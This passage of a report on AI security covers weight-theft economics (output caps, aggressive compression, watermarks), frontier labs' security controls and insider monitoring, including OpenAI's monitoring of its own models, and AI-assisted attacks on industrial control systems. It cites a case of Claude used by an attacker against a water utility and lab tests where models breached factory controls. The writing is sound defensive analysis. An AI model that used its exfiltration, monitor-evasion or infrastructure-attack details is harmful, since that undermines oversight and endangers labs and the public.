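| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 69% | 7% |
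| 5% | 6% | 99.7% | 31% |

A thief usually succeeds despite a tight cap if monitoring is poor, and without a cap usually escapes before even good monitoring detects the theft. Compressing the weights undoes much of the cap's benefit, but a defender can restore it by lowering the cap in the same proportion.

The same formula can be used to choose the cap. For a terabyte of weights compressed 16-fold to take a year to steal, a lab would have to limit outgoing data to about 2 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 330 English words a second, about as fast as 80 people can read. A research team could work within that limit, especially if it exported only summaries and results, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. They do not propose a specific cap and list the right threshold among the open questions.

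A cap on the total data a public AI service sends out would achieve little against weight theft, because ordinary traffic is so large. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that a model like GPT-4 has 100 million users a day, each receiving about ten pages of text. That comes to 3 terabytes a day, and the paper estimates the model's size at 3.6 terabytes. In little more than a day, the service legitimately sends out as much data as the weights contain. Each server therefore needs its own cap, set close to its share of ordinary traffic.

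A thief could steal the weights faster from a service that produces sound, pictures or video, because it sends out more data than a text-only service. Half an hour of speech contains about a thousand times as much data as ten pages of text, and half an hour of video nearly 40,000 times as much. Brown and colleagues suggest generating sound and pictures on separate machines, so that the servers holding the main model need to send out only text. Under their assumptions about how much of the traffic a thief could control, stealing the full file would take about 16 years from a text-only service and about four months from one that also sends each user a picture a day. If the thief compressed the file 32-fold, the times would fall to about six months and less than four days.

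RAND found that the experts disagreed about such caps. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, the two groups may have had different systems in mind, since a cap would disrupt a popular video service far more than an isolated research network.

### How small a thief can make the file

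Developers often compress models two- to fourfold so that they run more cheaply. They stop there because the compressed model has to work immediately. Brown and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, Georgia Tech and the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that a thief can compress a model further, accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. They tested this on two small open models from Alibaba, scoring each on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25 per cent.

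| Model | Bits per weight | Size reduction | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8× | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14× | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28× | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5× | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7× | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11× | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens of training text, about 0.01 per cent of what Alibaba used to train the original. The same amount of training on random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the compressed file had preserved the original model's abilities.

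However, the quiz score makes the result look better than it is. The repaired model's prediction error on ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, a substantial loss. The bigger model did much worse, dropping 22 points at 11-fold compression, though it got only a twentieth as much repair training.

The paper's headline range for compression goes up to 100-fold, but nobody has shown that a model compressed that far still works. The 100-fold figure is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. By that measure, larger models compress better, and Meta's Llama 3 70B still matched closely at 160-fold. Brown and colleagues lacked the computing power to test whether it could still answer questions. The larger of the two models they did test lost more performance, so a close numerical match is weak evidence that a compressed frontier model would work.

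A defender should still plan for 16-fold compression or more, because compression methods tend to improve and overestimating them sacrifices some bandwidth. Even eightfold compression, which barely degraded the smaller model, would cut the 116-day theft to about two weeks. Compression does give the defender one more chance to catch the thief, because monitoring might pick up the heavy computing that has to be done on the lab's own machines before anything is sent.

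### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the model.

Retraining a small model so that its weights had fewer patterns for compression to exploit made it 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. That would add less than a day to a seven-day theft.

A defence that Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023 keeps changing the weights while leaving the model's behaviour the same, so that pieces copied on different days no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo enough of the change to reuse a single layer with little effort. Recovering a whole model this way was much harder, so the defence may slow a thief down, but a lab should not rely on it.

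The researchers had the most success with a hidden watermark, a 128-bit code spread across the weights of one layer that records where and when the lab made that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether it survives attempts to remove it, and the repair of a compressed model used about 800 times as much training as their test.

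A lab could use a watermark to identify which server leaked its weights and roughly when, and so which intrusion to investigate. The watermark could also help prove in court that a rival's model was stolen. Watermarks cannot prevent theft, but they are worth having for these uses because they cost almost nothing.

### Where the labs stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, though Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

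Anthropic's own documents support that reading, although this is easy to miss because the company protects its strongest models to its own ASL-3 standard, which is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. According to ai.rud.is, ASL-3 as described in the August Risk Report is meant to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

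The standard's exclusion of states is consistent with SL3, but its exclusion of insiders is not, since RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop them. The February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), defines a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. "Sophisticated" therefore refers to access rather than skill, and the standard doesn't cover many of the people best placed to take the weights. The February edition also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

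Both editions list ten controls, including a second employee's approval for access to the weights, hardware keys for logging in, a ban on unapproved software on staff computers, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, and rejection of sensitive commands sent from outside approved networks. The last control would weaken attacks like the one in which an intruder used a single stolen developer token to get into a company's whole cloud system.

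Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. RAND does not expect caps on output until SL4, so Anthropic is ahead of its rating here. But RAND's version uses hardware to enforce the cap, while Anthropic describes its own as a network-level limit that makes large thefts slower and easier to detect. An intruder who took over the network equipment might be able to remove the limit. The August report redacts its caveats to six of the ten controls and does not identify which six.

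Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity from many providers, some with weaker security than others, and it thinks models' ability to attack is improving faster than defences are.

OpenAI has published less about its security. It tightened its rules after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025 that OpenAI believed had copied its own, according to Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims*. OpenAI moved important technology to offline computers, blocked unapproved outside connections, and limited who could know about a project. Staff working on its o1 model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for it. In December 2026 the company said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

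Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures slow research, and each lab fears falling behind the others. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A rule that applied to every lab would at least remove the disadvantage of tightening security first, though labs in other countries could ignore it. Anthropic told the newspaper that stopping state attackers needs more investment and cooperation with government, which has classified intelligence that the companies lack.

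### What is known to have been stolen

RAND counted two publicly known leaks of frontier weights, one of a Meta model in March 2023 and one of a Mistral model in January 2024. There is no public evidence that a foreign state has taken weights from OpenAI or Anthropic.

A lack of publicly known weight thefts offers only limited reassurance. RAND found that most intrusions by the best-resourced hackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and several national security experts told its researchers that the great majority of the state operations they knew of had never become public. Stolen weights would be especially hard to trace, because the original file stays in place and a state that used its copy only in secret would have no reason to reveal it.

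## What AI security agents can do inside a frontier lab

An AI security agent working for a lab can use the lab's source code, permission lists and logs, so it is most useful against attempts to steal the weights through software and settings. It is least useful against a bribe or a device planted in a server room. The table uses the nine groups into which RAND sorted 38 routes to the weights, but puts software and equipment suppliers on separate rows. The ratings are rough judgements.

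| Route to the weights | Help from an agent | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | Large | An agent can search, test and fix the lab's own code. Flaws in bought products wait for the supplier. |
| Using existing credentials | Large | It can find access that nobody needs and notice odd logins, though a careful thief may behave like the real employee. |
| Undermining the login system | Moderate | It can test the lab's own login code. A backdoor in a security product may look like ordinary design. |
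| Going round the main defences | Large | Looking for forgotten copies and wrong settings is tedious, and an agent can repeat the search every day. |
| Attacks specific to AI | Moderate | It can check machine-learning tools for planted code and flag customers who harvest answers. |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | Small | Someone who picks up signals from equipment leaves nothing in the logs. |
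| Physical access | Small | It can compare door records with work schedules, but guards and locks have to stop the intruder. |
| Suppliers of software | Moderate | It can list all outside code and read each update before the lab installs it. |
| Suppliers of equipment | Small | Someone has to inspect the chip or buy it from a maker the lab can trust. |
| People | Small | It can notice unusual behaviour, but a spy who does only what the job allows shows little of it. |

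### Flaws in the lab's own systems

OpenAI has published the most about using agents on its own code. Its *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the company's code-checking agent found a real case of the link-fetching flaw, which lets an outsider make a server contact internal addresses, and a critical flaw in the checks that keep customers' accounts apart.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a later, much larger search, an internal "code red" in which more than 250 people worked with agents on hundreds of systems. Agents helped map the systems, scanned the code and tried to reproduce suspected flaws in throwaway copies of selected services. They then looked up which team owned the affected service, wrote a patch and tested it, and people reviewed the consequential changes.

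Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day, before the map was complete. Identifying the right owner for each problem was a separate task, and after some refinement 90.6 per cent of the agents' assignments were accepted. Duplicates made up 37 per cent of findings, so OpenAI stopped sending them to teams until the agents got better at spotting duplicates.

Some of the copies at first lacked the right components or settings, so a failed test did not show whether the flaw was real. Once staff had worked through these problems, agents reproduced 19.5 per cent of the findings in a running copy, and the rate of false findings after this test was 0.81 per cent. Engineers rolled back 0.53 per cent of the fixes. They roll back a fix when it breaks a service, so this rate does not capture fixes that left part of a flaw open without breaking anything. Zhang and colleagues found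 many AI patches with faults that automatic checks had missed.

OpenAI also found that some patches its engineers had accepted were not yet running on all its servers. So even a lab that controls both the code and the machines remains exposed between accepting a patch and deploying it everywhere. OpenAI now has agents check the deployed fix as well as the patch.

Anthropic uses its Claude models from the design stage. One of its first security tools reads a new project's design document, compares it with a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and suggests protections. Anthropic says this saved the team that reviews new software most of its time. Claude also helps to review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and Anthropic's detection engineers have used it to build tools that triage alerts and speed up investigations. These are the company's own accounts, without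 a comparison group. Any time saved would still have been useful, because reviewers' time was scarce. In May 2025 only 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks.

Outside software is harder to check because the lab didn't write it. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a backdoor in one package, the widely used compression tool XZ Utils, gave attackers network access to machines that were otherwise isolated. RAND expects a lab at SL3 to keep an inventory of all its software, and one at SL4 to run only programs it has approved. An agent could keep the inventory current, compare each new version of a program with the last, and hold back any change it can't explain.

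### Testing the defences every day

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company is investing in automation that uses its models to attack the boundaries of its research network continuously, in simulation. Frequency matters because networks change. An engineer opens a connection for an experiment and forgets to close it. If such mistakes appear at random times, and the test can find them, the average delay before discovery depends only on the interval between tests:

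average delay = days between tests ÷ 2

On average, a new weakness goes untested for about six months if tests are yearly and half a day if they are daily. There are too few human specialists to attack a network every day, but agents can. RAND's measures for SL4 already include both manual and automated attempts to steal the weights, and a security team that can find zero-days itself.

OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. OpenAI sells those models, and its own sprint still needed 250 people. Its account of the sprint suggests how models could take over more of the work. Staff began with small batches and reviewed everything, then dropped manual steps as they came to trust the results. They also decided separately how much work an agent could do and what it could change.

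### Cutting the list of people who can reach the weights

An attacker could deceive, bribe or impersonate anyone who can reach the weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), employees who want access must use a hardware key, give a reason and get a second employee's approval, and their permission expires automatically. These steps control the official way in, but Anthropic also listed "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the things it still had to reduce. An agent would be well suited to finding them.

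Here is how such a review could work at a hypothetical lab. The folder that holds the weights has a list of 40 people who may open it. The agent starts from that list and maps every account, group, server and program, with a link wherever one can control another. It finds another 25 administrators who can add themselves to the list, and a further 135 engineers who can change code on the servers that load the weights and so could insert a line that copies the file. In total, 200 people have a path to the weights. The agent also finds an old copy of the weights on a test server, left behind after an experiment.

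The agent compares each person's access with what they used over the past year and what their current job needs. It proposes keeping access for 12 of the 40 people on the list, 3 of the 25 administrators and 15 of the 135 engineers, 30 people in all. It also proposes deleting the old copy.

Next the agent replays a year of logged requests against the new rules and lists every legitimate one that the rules would have refused. The rules would have blocked two jobs, a quarterly evaluation and the yearly recovery drill, so the agent changes its proposal to let both run under temporary permissions. The lab then applies the new rules for two weeks in a trial mode that records refusals without enforcing them, which catches work too recent to appear in the old logs. Neither test covers an emergency that has never happened, so the lab keeps a separate emergency procedure that requires two people.

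A security engineer and the owner of each system approve the changes. They should spend most of their time on the 30 people the agent recommends keeping, because wrongly keeping someone leaves a path to the weights open, while someone wrongly removed loses an hour waiting for a colleague to restore their access. The approvers should also judge some cases before they see the agent's recommendation, because people tend to accept a plausible verdict, as Bono's phishing trial showed.

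The agent can read permission records but can't open the weights or grant access to anyone. A small separate program carries out the approved access removals in batches. The lab repeats the review every week because people change jobs and keep their old rights.

The benefit depends on how likely attackers are to take over any one account. Suppose the chance is p per year for each of n people, and that attackers succeed or fail with each independently. The chance that they get at least one account, and the chance that they get at least two, are:

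at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

at least two = 1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

With p at an illustrative 1 per cent, the yearly chance that attackers hold enough accounts to reach the weights is:

| People with a path to the weights | One account is enough | Two accounts are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
| 30 | 26% | 4% |

With 200 people, a two-person rule alone leaves the lab badly exposed, because attackers will probably get two accounts. Shortening the list of people with access makes the rule effective. The true figures in the right-hand column are higher, because account thefts are not fully independent in real attacks. One flaw in the login system could expose every account at once, and a thief with one account can ask an unsuspecting colleague for approval.

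The two-person rule protects against a dishonest employee better than any agent does. If one of the remaining 30 people decides to sell the weights, the review won't have removed that person's access, but under the rule they would still need an accomplice or a colleague who approves without checking.

OpenAI reported in August that it was reducing standing privileges, meaning rights that a person or program holds all the time.

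### Watching for insiders

RAND's experts increasingly agreed that insiders were a major risk that spans many of RAND's categories of attack routes. AI models working inside government agencies can pose the same kind of risk, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026).

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, includes a plan described as "eyes on everything". By 1 January 2027, the company wants to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees and models. A rule can flag a large download, but an AI that also reads project plans and code reviews, in volumes no human team could read, could check whether the download fits what the person is working on.

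AI agents that monitor computer activity are more likely to catch an insider stealing weights than one leaking ideas. Weights take up terabytes, so a thief inside the lab eventually has to do something unusual, such as copying a huge file, weakening a control or asking for access that the job doesn't require. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some valuable research insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, and records of computer activity wouldn't show that.

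The records also have to cover the outside platforms where contractors work. The contractors whose unauthorised use of Mythos Preview came to light in April 2026 were working on such platforms, so records of a lab's internal work might not have covered them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, their way in stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

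OpenAI already monitors its own models more closely than any company could monitor its staff. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token during training runs and tests that involve tools, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors.

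When agents monitor employees, most alerts will be false because spies are even rarer than hostile logins, and each alert casts suspicion on a colleague. In RAND's interviews, the most controversial measures at the higher security levels were those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. To ease this conflict, RAND suggests using the copy-resistant software it expects at SL3. An agent could help build and test that software, which might reduce the need to monitor everyone.

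### What Anthropic has achieved so far

Anthropic's roadmap reports progress as of 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target | Reported status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-run attack tests that outperform outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Prototype of an extremely secure research environment | September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Proof that answers come from the right weights | September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
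| AI investigation of attacks by users of its products | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic's automated system attacked the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Across 24 combinations of question and filter, it beat the best human entry in Anthropic's bug bounties 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. The result is impressive but provides little evidence about weight theft, because breaking into a network is a different task and Anthropic hasn't reported a similar comparison for it.

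The next two goals were "moonshots", ambitious projects meant to protect against the best-resourced attackers. For the first, Anthropic built test environments and ran real work in them, mostly without the matching physical security, to measure how much extreme security would slow its staff. It also listed the controls it would need and has begun to use them.

For the second, it built a prototype that checks whether its service's answers come from a particular set of weights. As part of this, it now cryptographically signs all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault. If the check becomes reliable, a thief would find it harder to disguise pieces of the weights file as ordinary answers.

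The open list of improvements is less exciting but may matter more, since Anthropic says security depends on the weakest link. In October the company added the physical security of data centres to the list because it is now building its own.

### Protections an agent can't replace

Some attackers never touch the software that an agent monitors. Jain and colleagues describe this danger for labs that run their models on rented machines. The weights stay in the AI chips' memory for as long as the service runs, usually in large, orderly blocks. Someone with physical access could attach a device to the connection between the chips and the rest of the computer. Researchers have already rebuilt a neural network without error from recorded traffic on that connection alone.

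Confidential computing would encrypt this traffic, but Jain and colleagues point out that it leaves the contents of the chip's memory unencrypted, and that its 10 to 20 per cent delay deters many services. Their software defence scatters the weights around the memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble, with almost no loss of speed. It is meant only to make theft more expensive, and an attacker who takes over the host computer's operating system can defeat it.

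AI agents could help engineers write such software, but a lab still needs better hardware. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for the weights eighth. They put government background checks for staff in sensitive roles among the ten most cost-effective measures. Only a government can carry out their top priority, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

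An offline network would protect against internet attackers better than an agent would, because it removes the connection they need, but it also hinders research. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, and postponed its moonshot projects to put the resources into ordinary hardening. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It sees its limits on outgoing data as a step towards taking the weights offline, partly because setting those limits forced it to learn how data leaves its systems.

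In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had critical hacking abilities. In response, it strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights, restricted access to networks and tools, and paused Astra work that didn't yet meet the new rules. It also halted one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI says securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays". Agents could shorten such delays by moving each experiment into a secure environment and testing that it still runs.

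### A national sprint to SL5

Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's security levels, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies won't reach the highest level by themselves. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. As evidence, Nevo cites the labs' public commitments at the time. Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 for models that could substantially help cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely.

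Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year programme, led by the White House, to give the country the option of SL5. The government would develop the tools now and decide later whether labs must use them, so the programme would not by itself slow AI development. AI could speed up some of the programme's five parts much more than others.

Software would gain the most. Nevo wants the NSA to share its methods for auditing code, and DARPA to expand its work on rewriting and verifying software. Intel's translation trial cost two cents a line. At that rate, model fees for rewriting a billion lines of a lab's code would be about $20 million, though checking the result would cost far more.

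The part on operations includes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Agents could repeat the digital attacks between exercises, but they lack the agencies' classified knowledge and can't carry out physical break-ins.

For hardware, Nevo proposes releasing government anti-tampering technology, funding new secure chips and tracing the origin of every component. AI could read the supply records and help check chip designs, but factories would still have to make the chips. Nevo also suggests government-designed personnel screening, with the nuclear industry as a precedent. This screening depends more on changes to the law and on interviews than on computing.

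Facilities are the slowest and most expensive part. Nevo would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. These sites could also protect a model if its developer discovered only after training that it was dangerous. Full-size secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and run them in partnership with companies, as it does its national laboratories.

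Nevo's claim that the option would not slow work down is doubtful. Anthropic delayed its moonshot projects by four and a half months because ordinary security work needed the same resources, and a national programme would compete for the same few specialists. Paying for security that nobody may use is also harder to defend when the money goes to buildings rather than research.

Timing is the stronger argument for starting soon. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large, top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and a sprint of two to three years would end well after that. Since AI may shorten the software work further, the programme should start with the chips, buildings and vetting, which AI can't speed up.

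## Power grids, water systems and other industrial controls

The operator of a town's water pumps or a region's power lines has fewer security options than a frontier lab, which can rebuild a server in hours or cut a research network off from the internet. The operator's equipment has to keep running, and much of it carries out any command that reaches it. AI security agents can help mainly by finding and closing the routes to the equipment and by speeding up recovery, and less by fixing the equipment itself.

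### From the sensor to the operator's screen

In a small water system, a sensor in the tower measures the water level and sends it to a programmable logic controller at the pumping station. Many times a second, the controller reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. The program starts a pump if the level drops below four metres and stops it at six metres. An operator watches the level on a screen and can also use it to start the pump or change the two limits. Larger utilities use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to collect readings from many sites and send commands back.

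An electrical substation changes the voltage of power lines and switches them on and off. A remote terminal unit, or RTU, passes readings and commands between the equipment and a distant control room. Protection relays measure the current and open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when a line fails. They act without the control room because a person would react too slowly.

A remote operator of a water system knows only what the screen displays. An intruder who takes over the software between the equipment and the screen can drain a water tower while the screen shows it full. A mechanical gauge on the tower would still show the correct level, so such gauges are worth keeping.

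### Why the usual remedies fail

Many controllers don't check who sent a command. Their communication protocols date from a time when only people inside the plant could reach the wires, so a message that stops a pump carries no password or signature. A patch can't help, because the controller is working as designed. It stays exposed until the operator replaces it or stops outsiders from reaching it.

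Where a patch exists, it may have to wait months or years for a planned shutdown, the supplier's help and a regulator's approval, according to the trade magazine POWER. At a workshop on control systems recorded in the National Academies' *The Gates Are Open* (2024), one speaker said that fixing a single flaw in an old system may take a massive investment, and that industrial firms put safety before everything else.

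Some equipment will never get a patch because its maker has gone out of business or dropped the product. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, predicts in POWER that this will become more common as many suppliers spend their limited developer time on current versions, leaving a glut of unsupported software.

Even looking for flaws is risky, because an ordinary security scan sends unusual messages to every device and studies the replies, and an old controller may crash when it receives them. Jacobs's *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage* reports that researchers accidentally crashed a controller of a type that cools food in many supermarkets, simply by communicating with it incorrectly, and then found ten flaws in these controllers. A failed attack can interrupt a service for the same reason, according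 to Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026). An agent that learns by trial and error should therefore work on recordings and copies, not on a running plant.

Electric utilities may have both old equipment and few staff, according to Denaburg, who manages cybersecurity programmes at the American Public Power Association. A security product that produces a hundred alerts a day is of little use to a waterworks where the person who would read them also repairs the pumps.

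### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing weather, cyberattacks hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

At each farm, the attackers came in through a firewall that also handled remote logins. It was exposed to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Behind it, RTUs and other devices still had their factory-default passwords. The attackers damaged many of these devices so badly that they could not restart. The farms kept generating power, but the grid company could no longer monitor or control them remotely. CERT Polska calculated that Poland's grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms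 had stopped.

Some basic measures worked. Where somebody had changed the default password on the computer that ran the operator's screen, the attackers failed to guess the new one and left that computer undamaged. At the large heating plant, security software caught and blocked the attackers' data-wiping program, although signs of an intruder had appeared in the network as early as March.

Attackers had more success at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that they had stopped the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system. They got in over a private mobile network, which links an organisation's devices without using the public internet. A configuration mistake let any device on that network contact any other, and CERT Polska found the same configuration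 in many Polish organisations. The plant's operators reacted quickly, and customers did not lose their heating.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos point with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Nothing the attackers did at the wind and solar farms required AI. They seem to have used a partly automated routine that went through the devices in order of network address. When it failed on one device, it did not attack the later ones in that part of the network. An AI agent that tried another method after each failure would probably have destroyed more devices.

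### The 2026 attacks and AI's part in them

The attackers who locked US water operators out of their controllers in July 2026 also used simple methods. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that they targeted internet-exposed Rockwell Automation controllers in at least seven states. US officials reportedly suspected Iran, but investigators were also considering whether someone else had tried to make Iran look responsible. Two groups linked to Iran later claimed the Minnesota attack, according to Mondaq.

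Around the same time, an attack stopped a small British gas-turbine power plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed that attack or the American ones to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. The attackers may still have used it, because an AI-written script can look like any other. But an attacker needs neither AI nor special skill to change the password on an exposed controller.

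Dragos and Gambit Security found that an attacker who broke into the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work inside its office network. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified, without being told, that one system was a gateway to the water controls, and looked for a way in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

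The recognition may matter more than the failure. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that a lack of know-how has limited attacks on industrial plants. Plenty of criminals can break into an office network, but few would recognize an industrial gateway or know which valve to close once they were through it. A model that supplies some of this knowledge makes many more attackers dangerous.

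In August 2026 five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-assisted tools to write scripts for Siemens S7 controllers, which are common in factories, power plants and waterworks. The attackers had mostly been exploring and testing, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University, and the agencies had not confirmed any destructive attack.

### What models have done in the laboratory

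On 6 October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published the results of a test on real industrial equipment. Its Virginia laboratory imitates a factory, with office, intermediate and production networks, controllers from several manufacturers, a motor and a robotic arm. The testers told two frontier models which parts of the network to work in and gave them general directions, but no source code or engineering documents, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

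The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes. In a third, a model altered the wrong version of the operator's screen, noticed that nothing had changed in the control room, found the right version and took over the display. It also found that a single SCADA gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every controller it had identified, so access to the gateway gave access to all of them.

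Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* describes the limits of this evidence. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment, did not name the models, and had a person approve every exploit and every action that could move equipment. Nobody has independently repeated the test. The result is best read as a measure of how fast a model can work under human supervision, not of what it would do unattended in an unfamiliar factory.

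Firewalls, segmented networks and security software slowed the models or stopped some of their actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting that gave control to people on site prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often got around these protections, but each workaround took time and gave defenders another chance to notice.

Frenos, a company that sells attack simulations to industrial operators, tested how well ten AI models plan attacks. The 16,980 tests included 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 runs in a simulator, and success varied widely, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

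| Models | Complete plans that worked |
| --- | --- |
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Better of two foreign open-weight models | 36.2% |
| Better of two US open-weight models | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scores reflect weak ability, refusals or something else. It also told every model what the target was, what access it started with and which actions were possible, so the models only had to combine these into a working sequence. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* stresses that the results don't show that a model could find a real plant, get in and carry out the plan. Some plans also left out essential steps or assumed access that the model didn't have.

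An outside attacker would have to steal much of the information that Frenos handed over, whereas an operator already has it. The 90 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of what an agent could do for a defender who wants to find the weak routes into a plant. An attacker may also get only one quiet attempt, while a defender can run the same question many times. If a model finds a given route in 32 per cent of attempts and its failures are random, ten attempts will find it at least once about 98 per cent of the time:

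1 − (1 − 0.32)^10 ≈ 0.98

A model may miss the same route every time, so its failures aren't entirely random. Frenos measured this by counting the routes each model found at least once, separately from how often its attempts succeeded.

### Listing the devices and the routes to them

An agent's first task is to inventory the operator's equipment. POWER's advice to grid companies after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing starts with listing every program they run, down to the firmware versions and the third-party code in the firmware. An agent can build this inventory from purchase records, drawings, configuration files and recorded network traffic, without sending any messages to the equipment. It can then list where the sources disagree, such as a device that appears in the traffic but on no drawing. Somebody still has to visit the site, because a device that didn't communicate during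 the recording won't show up in the traffic.

The next step is to map which devices can reach which others. Frenos sells a product that does this on a digital twin, a software copy of the operator's network. The product directory CyberSecTools repeats the company's claim that it simulated more than 154,000 attack paths in 17 minutes. The accuracy of the copy matters more than the speed, because a twin that leaves out a contractor's modem will show a plant as isolated when it isn't.

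Japan's draft guidelines for infrastructure companies warn that closed networks are "not necessarily safe", as the smaller Polish heating plant shows. Its private mobile network was supposed to be separate from the internet. An agent that checked this against the network's actual rules might have found the mistake before the attackers did.

### Finding flaws and choosing which to fix

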